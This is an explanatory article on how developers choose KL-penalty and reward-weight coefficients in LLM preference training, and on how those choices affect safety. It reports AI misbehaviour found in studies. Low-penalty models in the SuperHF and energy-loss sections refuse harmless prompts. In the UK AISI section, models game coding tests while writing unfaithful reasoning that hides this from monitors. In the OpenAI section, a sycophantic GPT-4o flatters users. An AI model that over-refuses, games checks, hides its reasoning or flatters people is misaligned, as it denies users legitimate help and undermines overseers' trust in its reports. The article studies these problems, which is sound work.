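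According to Lambert, developers have since gone back to a small constant β or to none. TRL, a widely used training library, once included an adaptive controller, but its maintainers deleted it in a rewrite.

### Short sweeps

How informative a sweep is depends on the values it covers and the score used to choose among them. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) report both in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*. They compared a modified form of DPO with eight other preference methods on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and identified β and the peak learning rate as the most sensitive settings. For each method they reproduced, they tried two learning rates and two values of β, which were 0.01 and 0.1 for standard losses and 2 and 10 for methods that divide by response length. They kept the combination with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs.

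Testing two values of β a factor of ten apart can show which one is better, but not whether either is close to the best. A method that works best at β = 0.03 or 0.3 would look worse than it is.

Held-out DPO loss also has a weakness as a selection score, because the loss contains β and so changes with it even if the policy stays the same. Suppose the gap between the two log-ratios is 5 in favour of the preferred response. The loss on that pair is 0.47 at β = 0.1 and 0.67 at β = 0.01. If the gap is 5 in the wrong direction, the losses are 0.97 and 0.72. A higher β therefore lowers the loss on pairs that the model ranks correctly and raises it on pairs that it ranks wrongly. Held-out loss is a fair test of how well the policy and β together predict preferences, but it doesn't test the quality of the text that the model writes.

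Yuan and colleagues added to DPO an imitation loss on the preferred response, and tried values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 for its coefficient, λ. They stopped at 0.5 because at that value the imitation loss was about as large as the DPO loss at the start of training, and they wanted it to support the DPO loss without dominating it.

Other developers can easily apply this rule, and it also suggests that the code averages the imitation loss over tokens instead of summing it. At the start of training the policy equals the reference model, so the DPO loss is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69, at any β. For the added term to match it at λ = 0.5, the imitation loss must be about 1.4. That is a plausible average per token, but a sum over a response of several hundred tokens would be far larger. The paper's formula uses the loss for the whole response, so a developer who implemented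 it literally with λ = 0.5 would get a much stronger imitation term.

The team chose λ = 0.03 from five settings because it scored best on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to general instructions. They reported their result on the same benchmark, a gain of 1.8 percentage points over plain DPO in length-controlled win rate. The best of five scores is partly due to chance, so the gain would probably be somewhat smaller on a fresh set of prompts.

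The same reasoning applies to *Jais 2*, whose developers chose 0.1 after a sweep. This is the default that Rafailov and colleagues used for DPO. If the developers tried values above and below 0.1, the result is evidence that the default suits their data. If 0.1 was the highest or lowest value they tried, the best value may lie outside the range of the sweep.

### Values taken from papers and libraries

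Many developers use default or recommended coefficients without searching for better ones. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, used DPO as a baseline for a method that changes a model's internal activations without training it. They kept the default β of 0.1 for 100 and 1,000 preference pairs but raised it to 0.2 for 10,000, citing NVIDIA's guidance that higher values help prevent reward hacking when the preference data are more diverse. For SimPO they used a β of 2 and a margin of 1, following a recommended ratio between the two.

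A default saves time and makes papers easier to compare, but somebody else chose it for another model and dataset. Here, the number of passes through the data, the batch size, the weight decay and the warm-up also changed as the datasets grew, so no one can tell from the results whether the higher β helped. For their own method, by contrast, La Cava and Tagarelli used a grid search to find the best steering strength, layer, token position and random seed for each model and task. They concluded that the steering strength needs tuning, with the best values between 0.2 and 0.8.

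Developers inherit choices from software in the same way. Lambert notes that open-instruct, a public training library, currently uses a constant β of 0.05 and applies it directly in the loss. Anyone who copies this configuration adopts both choices. A change in the library can also change how developers choose the coefficient. After the TRL rewrite, a team that wanted adaptive control had to write the controller itself or stay on an old version.

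### Adjusting reward weights during development

When a reward has several parts, some developers watch each part during training and change the weights if one takes over. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *MENTOR*, did this while teaching small models to use tools such as a calculator or a code interpreter. For each problem, a much larger teacher model had already produced a solution. A small model's attempt could earn three rewards, each either 0 or 1:

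- correctness, if its final answer matched the teacher's;
- tool choice, if it used the same set of tools as the teacher, in any order;
- validity, if every tool call ran without an error.

The final weights on the three rewards were 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Choi and colleagues explain that an exhaustive search was impractical because every combination requires a full reinforcement learning run. Instead, they monitored the value of each reward and the overall learning curve. They changed the weights when one reward became so dominant that it suppressed the others, or when training became unstable, with erratic tool use or a sudden rise in invalid calls. They say they aimed to keep the three rewards in balance rather than maximise any one metric.

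This protocol catches problems that a fixed default would miss, but another team couldn't repeat it exactly because the appendix describing it gives no threshold for dominance or instability and no count of the adjustments. A reward's value is also an imperfect guide to its influence, since a reward that almost every response earns has a high average but almost no effect under GRPO. The reward's spread within each group of responses would be a better measure.

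Choi and colleagues then checked their choice by changing one weight at a time, and by trying equal weights. The first row below gives the scores with the chosen weights, and the other rows give the difference from those scores:

| Change to the weights | Mathematics | Function calling | Retrieval | Alignment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (scores with the chosen weights) | 27.95 | 31.52 | 21.08 | 88.63 |
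| Correctness raised to 1 | −0.26 | −0.58 | −1.16 | −1.92 |
| Correctness lowered to 0.5 | −1.11 | −0.77 | −0.86 | −0.42 |
| Tool choice lowered to 0.1 | −0.63 | −1.01 | −1.04 | −2.20 |
| Tool choice raised to 0.5 | −0.64 | −0.50 | −0.54 | +0.32 |
| Validity lowered to 0 | −0.98 | −1.34 | −2.46 | −1.61 |
| Validity raised to 0.3 | −0.44 | −0.44 | −0.22 | −0.29 |
| All three set to 0.33 | −0.89 | −0.78 | −0.67 | −0.58 |

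"Alignment" here refers to the teacher's use of tools, not to human values. The chosen weights score best on all three tasks, but Choi and colleagues trained each setting only once and compared all seven alternatives with the same run of the chosen weights. If that run happened to go well, the chosen weights would score higher in every comparison.

Two scores for the chosen method give a rough idea of the noise. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, it scored 28.63 in mathematics in the paper's main results, averaged over ten runs, and 27.95 in the sensitivity test. The difference of 0.68 is larger than the loss in mathematics from four of the seven alternatives. The clearest result is the drop of 2.46 points in retrieval when validity has no weight, plausibly because nothing then discourages malformed calls.

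Using equal weights lowered scores by less than one point on each task, even though equal weights can reward a wrong answer more than a correct one. With the chosen weights, a correct answer earns 0.7 even if the attempt fails on both other counts, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.4. With equal weights, a wrong answer that copies the teacher's tools and makes valid calls earns 0.66, twice as much as a correct answer that does neither. The effect on scores may be small because the three rewards usually rise together, so training seldom involves a trade-off between them. Weights matter more when the goals conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do for a dangerous request, so this test is a poor guide to how sensitive a safety reward would be to its weight.

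### Dropping the KL penalty

Some developers set the coefficient to zero, and they give different reasons for it. By Lambert's account, the GLM-5 team removed the penalty to speed up improvement during reinforcement learning. The Kimi recipes have no reference policy. Lambert's own group tested a small penalty for TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. The penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so the group set β to zero.

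The usual argument for removing the penalty on divergence from the starting model (setting β = 0) is that a verifiable reward is hard to exploit. Lambert shows a training run on a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model with this setting. Over about a million responses, the reward rose while the divergence first grew and then fluctuated, a pattern he calls healthy. He also says that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty.

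This argument applies only to rewards that a program can verify. A learned model or a grader usually scores whether an answer is harmless, honest or considerate, and a policy can exploit either one. DeepSeek limited its preference-based rewards to the end of training for this reason. A developer who copies β = 0 from a mathematics recipe into a run with a learned safety reward gives up a protection that the mathematics run didn't need.

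Some limits on the policy remain when developers remove the KL penalty. In long tasks with tools, the model that generates the responses often differs slightly from the model being trained, because it is a few updates old or runs on different software. Lambert considers this mismatch the main source of failure in such runs. In TMax, instability was absent in tasks under five turns and increased beyond ten. Recent recipes therefore leave out tokens whose probabilities differ too much between the two models. The DPPO algorithm estimates the distance between the two probability distributions, and Kimi's recipe uses an interval for the log-ratio.

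The developer also sets the cut-off for disagreement, but it doesn't replace β. The cut-off limits how far the policy can move from the model that wrote the latest responses. That model is updated throughout the run, so many small permitted steps can add up to a large departure from the starting point. If a report gives only the cut-off, readers can't tell how far the policy moved in total.

### Why searches are small

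The number of runs in a full search grows quickly with the number of coefficients. Trying five values each for β, two reward weights, the safety-data share and one auxiliary coefficient would take 3,125 runs. Yuan and colleagues report that DPO training on an 8-billion-parameter model takes about seven hours. At that rate, running their two-by-two grid one setting at a time would take about 28 hours, and trying all five values of λ at each point would take almost six days. Reinforcement learning needs more compute per run because the model has to generate new responses throughout training.

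Ziegler and colleagues found that the same β can lead to quite different divergences with different random seeds, so developers need several runs per setting to separate the effect of β from chance. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) faced this problem in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, when they reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarisation. OpenAI had searched separately for the settings of supervised fine-tuning, the reward model and PPO. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for all three stages and ran everything with four seeds at three model sizes, which required 12 complete pipelines for one configuration. Testing five values of β with the same seeds and model sizes would have meant training 60 policies.

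Changing one coefficient at a time, as Choi and colleagues did, takes far fewer training runs than a full grid search, but it misses interactions between coefficients. For example, raising the weights on correctness and tool choice together might help even if raising either one alone hurts.

For β, the mathematics offers a cheaper approximation. In the formula for the best policy, dividing β by a factor *k* raises exp(r/β) to the power *k*, and exp(r/β) is itself proportional to the ratio between the best policy and the reference model. It follows that

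$$\pi^*_{\beta/k}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^*_{\beta}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{k}$$

In the earlier example with two answers, the second had a reference probability of 0.1 and reached 0.232 at β = 1. Setting *k* to 2 gives the second answer a weight of 0.1 × (0.232/0.1)² = 0.538 and the first a weight of 0.655. The second answer's share is then 0.45, which matches the optimum at β = 0.5. A developer can therefore estimate the effect of several values of β from one trained model. The estimate is exact only if training has reached the optimum, and applying the formula token by token adds another approximation, so the method is better suited to narrowing the search than to replacing the final run.

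*KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses this relation during training. For each preference pair, the method estimates how a policy with a slightly different β would treat the two responses, then sets β for that pair. The estimate requires almost no extra computation because DPO already runs the reference model on every pair. β therefore takes many values in a single run, and a report would have to describe how it varied across the data and over time.

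### What the winning setting was good at

In these cases, developers chose the coefficients using held-out loss, win rate, reward, stability and final divergence. None of these directly measures harmful compliance or over-refusal. Yuan and colleagues also checked that their models kept their general abilities, using tests of knowledge, common sense, factual accuracy and mathematics, but a model could keep all of these and still become more willing to help with a dangerous request.

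Developers who choose a coefficient by its score on a general benchmark can miss differences in safety. Two values of β could produce models that answer ordinary questions identically, even though one refuses requests for weapons instructions and the other complies. If the benchmark contains no such requests, the models' scores will differ only by noise, and the developer might choose between them on a tenth of a point. Even if it contains a few, a small gain on the many ordinary prompts can outweigh a serious failure on the dangerous ones. Selecting a coefficient this way therefore provides no evidence that it is safe, although it may be.

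A developer can also use different priorities in training and evaluation. For InstructGPT, OpenAI put helpfulness to the user first during training. In the final evaluation, it asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these were what it really cared about. The evaluation could reveal a problem caused by the training priorities, but only after OpenAI had chosen them.

Measuring each goal separately shows whether a change in the weights improves one goal at the expense of the other, which a single overall preference would hide. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* combined a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 in one set of runs and 0.6 and 0.4 in another. It used a judge model to decide separately which response was more helpful and which was more harmless. Meta's experiment with the amount of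 safety data for Llama 2, covered in a later section, also examined both goals.

The cost of training explains why developers try few settings, but not why they test those settings on so few outcomes. Once a sweep is finished, they could run each model on dangerous requests and on harmless requests that sound dangerous, without any further training. The results would show whether the setting with the highest win rate was also among the safer ones.

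## How much does the penalty for departing from the starting model change behaviour?

Raising β increases the penalty for any departure from the reference model, so almost by definition the trained policy ends up closer to it. It is less clear whether a policy that stays closer also behaves better, and experiments that vary only β have had mixed results.

### Does the penalty improve the policy or only stop it sooner?

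In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters, so that they could measure over-optimisation without paying people to judge huge numbers of responses. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the team trained smaller proxy reward models to predict its choices. They then trained policies against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the responses had improved.

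Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they found that the gold score of PPO policies followed

$$R_{\mathrm{gold}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants. The score climbs at first, peaks where log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1, and then falls. Larger proxies have a smaller *b*, so a policy can move further from its starting point before its responses get worse.

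Most of these runs had no KL penalty. In one experiment, Gao and colleagues varied β, with 1.2 billion parameters in both the policy and the proxy. At a given divergence, the gold score was the same whether β was high or low, so the penalty didn't steer policies towards better responses. It did raise the proxy score at a given divergence. A higher β made the run settle at an earlier point on the same gold-score curve, which Gao and colleagues compare to stopping the training early.

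If this holds generally, β matters only because it determines where a run ends. A developer with a reliable measure of quality could drop the penalty, save the model at intervals and keep the best version. But Gao and colleagues warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. They also note that PPO discourages each update from moving far from the policy's recent version, which slows the drift from the starting model even at β = 0. An algorithm without that restraint may need the explicit penalty more.

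Two later sweeps are consistent with the coefficient changing where training stops along a curve of reward against divergence from the starting model. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the coefficient for PPO and for a new algorithm, on summarisation and on dialogue, and plotted reward against divergence at the end of training. On each task, the two algorithms produced nearly the same curve. The reward is a reward model's score, so the comparison can't show whether people would have preferred the responses.

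*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep of β on summarisation with a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, trained with the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO. Higher values of β kept the policy closer to the starting model but also limited what it could discover. An alternative method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached the highest gold score at a moderate divergence. The paper promotes this method, but its explanation is plausible: β limits how far the policy moves without distinguishing improvements from exploits. Improving the policy at the same divergence therefore requires changing something other than β.

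### Repetition and needless refusals at low β

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO at ten values of β and reported the reward at the end of each run:

| β | Reward | Gain over β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.86 | – |
| 0.01 | −2.84 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | −2.84 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | −2.77 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | −2.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | −1.85 | 1.01 |
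| 0.25 | −2.07 | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | −2.21 | 0.65 |
| 0.35 | −2.18 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | −2.13 | 0.73 |

In experiments by Mukobi and colleagues, removing the penalty for divergence lowered the policy's reward, even though it allowed the policy to optimise reward more freely. Policies trained with the four weakest penalties scored about as low as plain LLaMA-7B, which averaged −2.73 on the test prompts. The team attributes the low scores to unstable training.

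Each figure is an average over 400 responses. The scores of another RLHF model in the paper have a standard deviation of 1.76, which would give each average a standard error of about 0.09. The jump between β = 0.1 and β = 0.2 is ten times that standard error, while the differences among the values from 0.25 to 0.4 are mostly small enough to be noise. β = 0.2 may look better than it is, partly because the team had tuned the other settings for its best run and kept them fixed, so a different β might have done well with, say, a lower learning rate. Another reason is that PPO was generally fragile in this project, and 37 per cent of the PPO runs diverged in a broader search over settings.

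The same paper shows the opposite effect on reward with the method it introduces, SuperHF. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt and is trained, under a KL penalty, to imitate the one that a reward model scores highest. Reward was highest with a KL coefficient of zero, but the responses became very similar to one another. At 0.35, reward was slightly lower and the responses were about as varied as the original model's.

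When asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, one of the SuperHF models trained without a penalty replied that the conversation could not continue because the user's content violated community standards. It gave this reply, or a close variant, to almost every prompt in a set meant to provoke harmful output, and to some ordinary prompts. A developer who chose the coefficient by reward alone would have avoided the unstable PPO runs but picked this model.

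Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, found similar failures on Llama 3 8B. They compared PPO, with and without a KL penalty, to their own method, EPPO, which penalises changes in how much the size of the model's activations drops across its final layer. GPT-4 judged pairs of responses. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version of PPO won against EPPO, counting a tie as half a win:

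| Test prompts | PPO without a penalty | PPO with a tuned KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness set | 15.5% | 26% |
| Anthropic's harmlessness set | 16% | 37.5% |
| AlpacaFarm (general instructions) | 22% | 34.5% |
| Reddit posts to summarise | 23.5% | 30.5% |

The penalty made the largest difference on the harmlessness prompts, but this doesn't mean that the unpenalised model helped with dangerous requests. Miao and colleagues list irrelevant material, heavy repetition and refusals of acceptable requests as reward hacking in dialogue, and one of their examples is a model that answers a harmless question with safety advice.

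Both teams trained their reward models on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless responses. Refusing is a safe way to score well with such a model, which probably explains why weak penalties led to over-refusal in both projects. A reward model trained mainly on users' approval would have different errors, and a policy that exploited them might flatter people instead.

### The best value depends on the task and the reward model

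Miao and colleagues also tested five strengths of the KL penalty, again comparing each with EPPO. Counted in the same way, the results were:

| β | Share won, dialogue | Share won, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 25.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.001 | 30.5% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 34.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 30.5% |
| 0.5 | 28.5% | 25.5% |

Varying the penalty coefficient over a 5,000-fold range changed the share by 9 points for dialogue and 6 for summaries. The weakest penalty did only slightly better than none. The best coefficient was 0.01 for dialogue and 0.1 for summaries, and using one task's best value for the other would have lost 3 to 5 points. These figures are indirect, because the team never compared two penalty strengths with each other. The team also gives no error bars, so a gap of 2 or 3 points may be chance, but the rise and fall in the dialogue column is probably real.

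Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, trained the 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 with PPO against two reward models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, setting the penalty coefficient β between 0.01 and 0.05. With the smaller reward model, average performance on 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. With the larger one, it declined less and peaked at a lower β. They chose a β of 0.05 for runs with the smaller reward model and 0.0325 for runs with the larger.

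Ivison and colleagues explain this by the larger reward model's robustness. It has fewer errors to exploit, so the policy can safely optimise harder against it. Gao and colleagues' curves support this explanation, since the gold score peaked later for larger proxy reward models. The scale of the rewards, which Ivison and colleagues didn't normalise, could also explain the result. The effect of β depends on its ratio to the rewards, so if the larger model's scores were closer together, the same β would have restrained the policy more, and the best β would have been lower for that reason alone. Ivison and colleagues say that PPO was quite robust to differences in scale, but the β experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

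The best β also depended on the benchmark. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was highest at the lowest β, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 is also the judge in AlpacaEval 2, so a policy optimised harder against the reward model scored higher with the judge. A developer who tuned β on AlpacaEval 2 alone would have made the model worse at mathematics without noticing. The 11 benchmarks include one for toxic text and one for over-refusal, but the team plots only mathematics, AlpacaEval 2 and the overall average against β, so the effect on safety is unknown.

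### Sweeps in which little changed

In some experiments, the penalty had almost no effect. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) compared methods for making bad outputs rarer. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.1 or 1 gave essentially the same results as no penalty, so the experiments used 10. A team that had tested nothing above 1 could easily have concluded that the penalty was irrelevant. The paper also explains why a penalty strong enough to affect training limits safety. Once training is close to the optimum of the penalised objective, any further reduction in bad outputs must lower the average return, which includes the penalty.

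In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) trained models to favour or disfavour one value and looked for side effects on the others. They used ten values from Schwartz's theory of basic human values, such as security, power and hedonism. Before and after training, they had each model rate actions in short everyday scenes to measure how strongly it supported each value. Their side-effect score measures how closely the shifts in different values go together from scene to scene.

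For DPO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, they tried three values of β:

| β | Average gain on the target value | Side-effect score | Agreement with the ranking at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.135 | – |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.127 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 0.014 | 0.128 | 0.78 |

The last column gives the rank correlation between lists of the values most involved in the side effects. Chen and Shen conclude that the relation between gains and side effects holds under large changes in β. The total score did stay almost constant over a fifty-fold range of β, but the correlation of 0.78 suggests that β had some influence on which values moved together.

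The result is weak evidence that β is harmless in general. Support for a value runs from −1 to 1, so a gain of 0.015 means training barely moved even the value it targeted. In the paper's main comparison, with β at 0.1, DPO moved the target by 0.08 to 0.15, though in the wrong direction for security. The side-effect score stayed between about 0.09 and 0.15 for four models, whether the team used prompts, supervised fine-tuning or DPO. Because the score varies so little with the method, it is unlikely to show the effect of a change in β.

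### Does a KL constraint keep a model safe during training on verifiable rewards?

None of the sweeps so far measured how often a model carries out harmful requests. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, study this for RLVR with a theorem and tests. They treat each response as following a path *r*, a pattern of reasoning and wording, and assume that *r* determines both the probability of success, *g(r)*, and the probability of a safe response, *s(r)*.

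The closed-form optimum given earlier multiplies the probability of each path by a factor *w(r)* = exp(*g(r)*/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The average safety of the best policy is therefore the average of *s* × *w* under the reference model, divided by the average of *w*. Subtracting the original safety gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[w]}$$

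Cho and colleagues state this as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their derivation gives an equality. They also assume that success and safety are statistically independent, which makes the covariance zero. Safety therefore doesn't change, whatever the value of β.

We learn more about β from the theorem when the second assumption fails. Suppose half of the reference model's responses to a prompt earn the reward, and that 75 per cent of these are safe, as are 95 per cent of the rest. The reference model is then safe 85 per cent of the time, while the best policy is safe 84.5 per cent of the time at β = 10, 80.4 per cent at β = 1 and 75 per cent at β = 0.1. A strong penalty reduces the loss of safety by limiting how much the policy learns about the rewarded task.

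Cho and colleagues also derive a worst-case limit that doesn't require independence. The change in safety can't exceed the square root of the χ² divergence (another measure of difference between distributions) between the best policy and the reference model. In the same example, the limit is 5 percentage points at β = 10, 46 at β = 1 and nearly 100 at β = 0.1, where it no longer rules anything out. The team trained its own models with a β of 0.0001 or 0.001.

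A further difficulty is that the objective averages only over training prompts, in this case mathematics or programming problems. Neither the reward nor the penalty applies to a request for hate speech, because no such request appears in training. The model's response to one depends on how the effects of mathematical training spread to other topics, and the theorem doesn't describe that. The tests therefore carry more weight than the proof. They use five collections of harmful prompts:

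- I-CoNa, with 178 instructions to produce hate speech
- I-Controversial, with 40 prompts on polarising subjects
- I-PhysicalSafety, with 100 prompts about physical dangers
- Q-Harm, with 100 harmful questions
- I-BeaverTails, with 1,000 harmful prompts of many kinds

Two automatic graders scored responses from six RLVR models and from the models they started from. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful responses by 3.2 percentage points. The average harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 4, barely changed. For two models trained with SFT on reasoning examples, the rate of harmful responses rose by 25 percentage points and the score by 0.83.

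The average for RLVR conceals differences between starting models. These are the harmful rates on I-BeaverTails, the largest collection:

| Starting model | Before RLVR | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 62.6% | 52.6% |
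| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, REINFORCE++ | 62.6% | 38.0% |

The large falls came from a mathematics model that had answered most harmful prompts before RLVR. The other four rates rose, and the 32-billion-parameter model's rise of 5.8 points is nearly four times its standard error. The two SFT models started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and reached 27.5 and 50.3 per cent. RLVR on mathematics and code thus reduced safety far less than SFT did in these two cases, but it still reduced safety in at least one model.

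The experiment provides no evidence that the KL penalty caused the result. Cho and colleagues never varied β, and other groups had trained three of the six RLVR models and both SFT models, on different data. At coefficients as low as 0.0001, the penalty may have had very little effect. A run with β = 0 and otherwise identical settings would have shown whether the penalty was necessary.

### The penalty and written reasoning

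Many reasoning models write out their thinking, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of misbehaviour. Monitoring works only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it matches what the model then does. In June 2026 the Model Transparency team at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Preliminary investigation: KL penalties in RL can increase CoT unfaithfulness*.

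The team trained models on very hard programming problems whose tests had known weaknesses. The team instructed the models not to exploit these weaknesses, but the reward depended only on passing the tests and using the right format, and the models learned to exploit them anyway. They compared training with the KL penalty on (β = 0.02) and off, keeping everything else the same. A language model then judged whether the models' reasoning matched the programs they submitted.

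The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 consistently reasoned less faithfully with the penalty across three random seeds. About 70 per cent of the reasoning from a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size was unfaithful without the penalty, and almost all of it was unfaithful with the penalty, but this comparison used only one seed.

The team's preferred explanation is that the penalty pulls the policy's reasoning back towards what the reference model would have written, which is an account of an honest attempt at the problem. This happens once the policy can exploit a test without reasoning about it first, because the content of the reasoning then no longer affects the reward. The program continues to exploit the test. When the team applied the penalty only to the program, the rate of unfaithfulness roughly halved. This supports the explanation, but the penalty on reasoning tokens isn't the whole cause.

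The penalty made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the total loss, so a developer judging it by its size would probably have dismissed it.

The setting was narrow, with three fixed weaknesses that worked on every problem, and the researchers tested only one nonzero β. They don't know whether leading developers use such a penalty in production. Removing it also isn't clearly safer overall. Models that exploited the tests with faithful reasoning were easier to monitor, but they showed about three times as much misaligned behaviour in separate evaluations.

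Some developers say they don't train on a model's written reasoning, to keep it useful for monitoring. That claim is incomplete if a KL penalty covers the reasoning tokens, because the penalty rewards some ways of reasoning over others. UK AISI asks companies that make the claim to disclose any such implicit rewards. For the KL penalty, a developer would need to report β and which tokens it applies to.

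### When β matters

The penalty's benefit depends on how accurate the reward is. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes the penalty as a way to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate, though it also limits what the policy can learn. The penalty helps a lot when the policy can easily reach outputs that the reward model scores wrongly, as it could with the 13-billion-parameter reward model in Ivison and colleagues' work. With a more accurate reward, such as a sound check of the final answer, the penalty helps less but still limits learning.

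**Quality of the reference model.** A penalty preserves the starting model's behaviour, whether good or bad. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) includes an RLVR test in which training itself reduced reward hacking by about 10 percentage points relative to a baseline derived from the starting model. Raising β to 0.3 cancelled this improvement and lowered accuracy from 97.8 to 82.1 per cent, averaged over ten seeds. The same penalty would have helped if training had made reward hacking more common.

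**Length of training.** Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. A policy that has moved 1 nat after 100 steps would be at about 25 nats after 500 steps and 100 nats after 1,000. At β = 0.02, the corresponding penalties would be 0.02, 0.5 and 2 points. If a correct answer earns one point, the penalty is negligible in the shortest run and outweighs the reward in the longest. A short pilot sweep over β can therefore miss an effect that appears in the full run.

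PPO and GRPO score new responses during training, so the policy can produce a response that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and training then reinforces it. DPO trains on a fixed set of responses and never rewards new ones, which removes this route to over-optimisation.

In DPO, β can also have little effect early in training. At the start, each pair's contribution to the gradient is β/2 times a quantity that doesn't depend on β. Adam, the usual optimiser, largely cancels constant factors in the gradient, so the first steps are nearly the same at β = 0.01 and β = 0.5. The steps differ once the policy has learned to separate the responses. When the gap between the two log-ratios reaches 5, a pair's contribution has fallen to 15 per cent of its starting value at β = 0.5 but is still at 98 per cent at β = 0.01.

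Chen and Shen may have stopped training before this difference could build up, which would explain why the gains were equally small at every β. DPO can be sensitive to β. In the results that Fan and colleagues reproduced, a higher β clearly hurt or helped, depending on how far apart the paired responses were in quality.

The penalty can preserve behaviour that the reward ignores. When two responses earn the same reward, the best policy at any β above zero keeps them in the same proportion as the reference model. At β = 0 the objective doesn't favour either response, so the policy may drift. The UK AISI result shows that the penalty can matter even when it is a small part of the loss, because no other term was acting on the content of the reasoning. In a run that rewards only correct answers, the same could apply to tone, honesty about uncertainty or the treatment of dangerous requests.

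## How much do the weights on reward signals change the model?

### Two incidents at OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the system prompt on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

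The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Adding reward signals can change which answer training favours, even if the weight on the primary signal stays the same. In an invented example, a flattering answer scores 0.4 points less than a candid one on the primary signal. One new signal gives the flattering answer an extra 0.3 points, and another gives it 0.15. The candid answer still scores higher overall if only one of these signals is added, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 0.05 and training starts to favour it.

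OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. Its automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations that could delay a launch measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The user trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of approval that the signal encouraged.

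OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a much less serious habit to a reward. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI later found that an optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the mentions of "goblin". These figures imply that Nerdy responses mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did.

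OpenAI then compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same training task that did not. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked, the reward for the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the responses with these words. OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures also became more common without those instructions, by nearly the same proportion.

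The habit of mentioning creatures also persisted after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. GPT-5.5, which had started training before the company found the cause, never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned creatures more often than its predecessor. Its fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. Setting a reward's weight to zero therefore may not remove a habit if developers reuse text from earlier models.

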